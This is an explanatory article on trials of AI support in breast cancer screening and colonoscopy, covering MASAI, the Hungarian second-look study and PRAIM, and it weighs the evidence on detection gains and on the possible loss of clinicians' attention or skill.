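Women screened with AI support had 12% fewer interval cancers than those screened without it (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000). This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's non-inferiority margin was 20% more, so AI support narrowly passed. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but the trial can't establish that. The trial did show that radiologists could do 44% less reading without a large increase in interval cancers.

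Radiologists with AI support also found 29% more cancers at screening, with almost no increase in false alarms. Sensitivity, with interval cancers counted as misses, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Finding any extra cancer raises sensitivity, even if that cancer was harmless. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers.

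Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that standard reading would have caught at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. AI screening did not find more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are confined to the milk ducts and are the least likely to become dangerous. Both findings make widespread overdiagnosis less likely. The next round of screening should be more informative, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the software helped radiologists find them early. The published results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

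### Dividing by risk is different from dividing by human error

MASAI divided the work by how likely each woman was to have cancer and used no information about which cancers radiologists overlook. An obvious tumour would usually score 10 and go to two radiologists, although one would probably have seen it. A faint tumour that the AI also overlooked would go to only one radiologist, instead of the two in standard care.

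*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests how often this could happen. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single reader would therefore have read the mammograms for more than half of the cancers that screening had missed. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. Its scores matched radiologists' findings more closely, but it was no better at detecting the cancers they had missed, though many of those may have been invisible on the mammogram.

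In MASAI, radiologists with AI support found 31 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 40 in the control group, though this difference could be due to chance. This result does not support the evidence from some of the earlier comparisons that AI might be better than radiologists at finding lobular cancers.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of sending cases to one or two readers from the effect of the marks, because the AI group had both. Taking the second reader away from 93% of mammograms is unlikely to have increased detection by itself. The extra cancers were probably found because radiologists had the scores and marks, or because they had more time for each case, while the division of work saved labour. Testing this would take four groups: one with standard reading, one with only the division of work, one with only the marks and one with both. If the marks alone worked as well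 as both together, a hospital with enough radiologists could keep two readers for everyone and add the marks.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent reader. AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's gain may have been larger because it used different software or because its radiologists could see the AI's results as they read.

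### A second look at what two radiologists passed

Ng and colleagues tested a way to catch cancers that radiologists miss. At four screening sites in Hungary, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. If they decided not to recall the woman, software called Mia checked the mammogram. If Mia flagged it, another radiologist reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked and made the final decision.

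The table shows the results of a pilot and of the first seven months of routine use. Three radiologists reviewed each flagged case in the pilot, but only one did in routine use.

| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Cancers found by double reading | 126 | 238 |
| Cases flagged for another look | 1,024 | 1,186 |
| Extra women recalled | 22 | 48 |
| Extra cancers found | 13 | 11 |

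The second look found 24 extra cancers, about 7% more than double reading alone, and led to 70 extra recalls. About one in three of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in five of the recalls after double reading. The reviewers examined about 92 flagged mammograms for each cancer they found. Ng and colleagues calculated that in routine use a stricter threshold would have reduced flagged cases from 1,186 to 457 and extra recalls from 48 to 24, while missing only one of the 11 cancers.

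The AI's contribution is easier to identify here than in MASAI. Two radiologists had already cleared each of the 24 women, so without the second look the women would have received a normal result. But the reviewing radiologists, who read about 25,000 mammograms a year, twice as many as the other readers, might have found some of these cancers without the AI's marks.

The Hungarian study is weaker evidence than MASAI in other ways. It had no randomised control group, and it followed women for only two to nine months, which is too short to count interval cancers. Some of its authors worked for Kheiron, the company that makes Mia. The second look increased total reading by 4% to 6%, whereas reading fell by 44% in MASAI, so a programme that is short of radiologists may not have the staff for it.

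Like the heart-attack model, Mia was trained to recognise disease in general, not clinicians' mistakes. Ng and colleagues used it to look for those mistakes by running it only after the radiologists had decided.

### The German safety net

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used AI. The software tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" alert appeared only if a radiologist called a mammogram clear that the software had rated highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

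Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. The alert appeared when one radiologist had called the mammogram clear, and the second might still have noticed the cancer, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed.

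The radiologists also caught some of the AI's mistakes, finding 20 cancers among the mammograms it had tagged as normal. They typically spent only 16 seconds on each of these mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists using AI found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without recalling more women. This estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction, before which the difference was about 8%. The correction was needed because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it for mammograms tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, so the group without AI contained more of the suspicious cases.

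More than half of the estimated increase was in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. PRAIM did not yet have figures for interval cancers, so it cannot show how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women diagnosed. Those figures would also show whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

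A trial of chest X-rays shows that using radiologists' time better does not always benefit patients. AI sorted 93,326 X-rays at five NHS hospitals so that radiologists could report the most urgent first. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. According to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust whose researcher led the trial, patients still had to wait for a CT scan and clinic appointments, and faster reporting could not shorten those waits.

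### What happens to clinicians' skills

All these designs depend on radiologists continuing to read as well as before. A Polish study of colonoscopy gives some reason to doubt that they will. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

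Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software highlighted possible growths on the screen. The centres switched it on only on certain days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

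Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 22.4% of 648. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient did not change.

The AI may not have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and busier doctors may have hurried. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers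 an important omission because time strongly affects how many adenomas a doctor finds. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been high by chance.

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less able. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and their skills are unlikely to have faded in three months. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

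The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after losing it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill by the end of the trial.

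The Norwegian result does not rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The doctors studied by Pedersen and colleagues had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Any loss of attention might disappear once the AI is gone for good. A hospital that usually uses AI but sometimes has to work without it would be more like the Polish centres.

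Early experience with AI may help doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in their own colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

### Trials in which the control group changes too

A loss of attention could also make AI look better in trials than it is. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when it was on and 22.4% when it was off. A trial that covered only this period would seem to show a benefit from AI, although both figures were lower than the 28.4% from before its introduction.

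MASAI could have had the same problem, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rates for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. Combined with the final totals, these imply rates of roughly 7.2 and 4.5 for the remaining 26,000 or so. The control group's fall from 5.1 to 4.5 could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that the radiologists got worse at reading without AI.

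The rise in the AI group could also be due to chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software. The radiologists often found out soon after recalling a woman whether she had cancer, so they could see when the AI had been right.

### Keeping a system fitted to its clinicians

Deferral systems use clinicians' past accuracy to decide which cases to send them. If using AI for some cases makes radiologists less careful with the rest, a system fitted to their old mistakes will keep sending them cases that the AI would now read better. CoDoC's results on past mammograms were promising, but they cannot show how quickly this might happen, because no radiologist had worked with the system.

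Clinicians can also improve, which leaves less for the AI to add. At the stricter threshold, the second look in Hungary would have found 1.2 extra cancers per 1,000 women in the pilot but 0.6 in routine use. The radiologists may have learned from the cases they missed. But the pilot also had three reviewers for each flagged case, while routine use had one, and the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

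The AI being compared with clinicians can also change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on running Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites, where the mammograms differed enough from the earlier data that the system's threshold needed adjusting. In PRAIM, the developers updated the AI models three times during the study.

A hospital could use unaided readings to check its AI and also to detect changes in how well its clinicians read. The Hungarian design produces these readings automatically, because two radiologists read every mammogram before they learn whether the AI has flagged it. If a programme used MASAI's method for everyone, radiologists would see the AI's score before every reading, so the programme would have to set some mammograms aside to test how well radiologists read without it.
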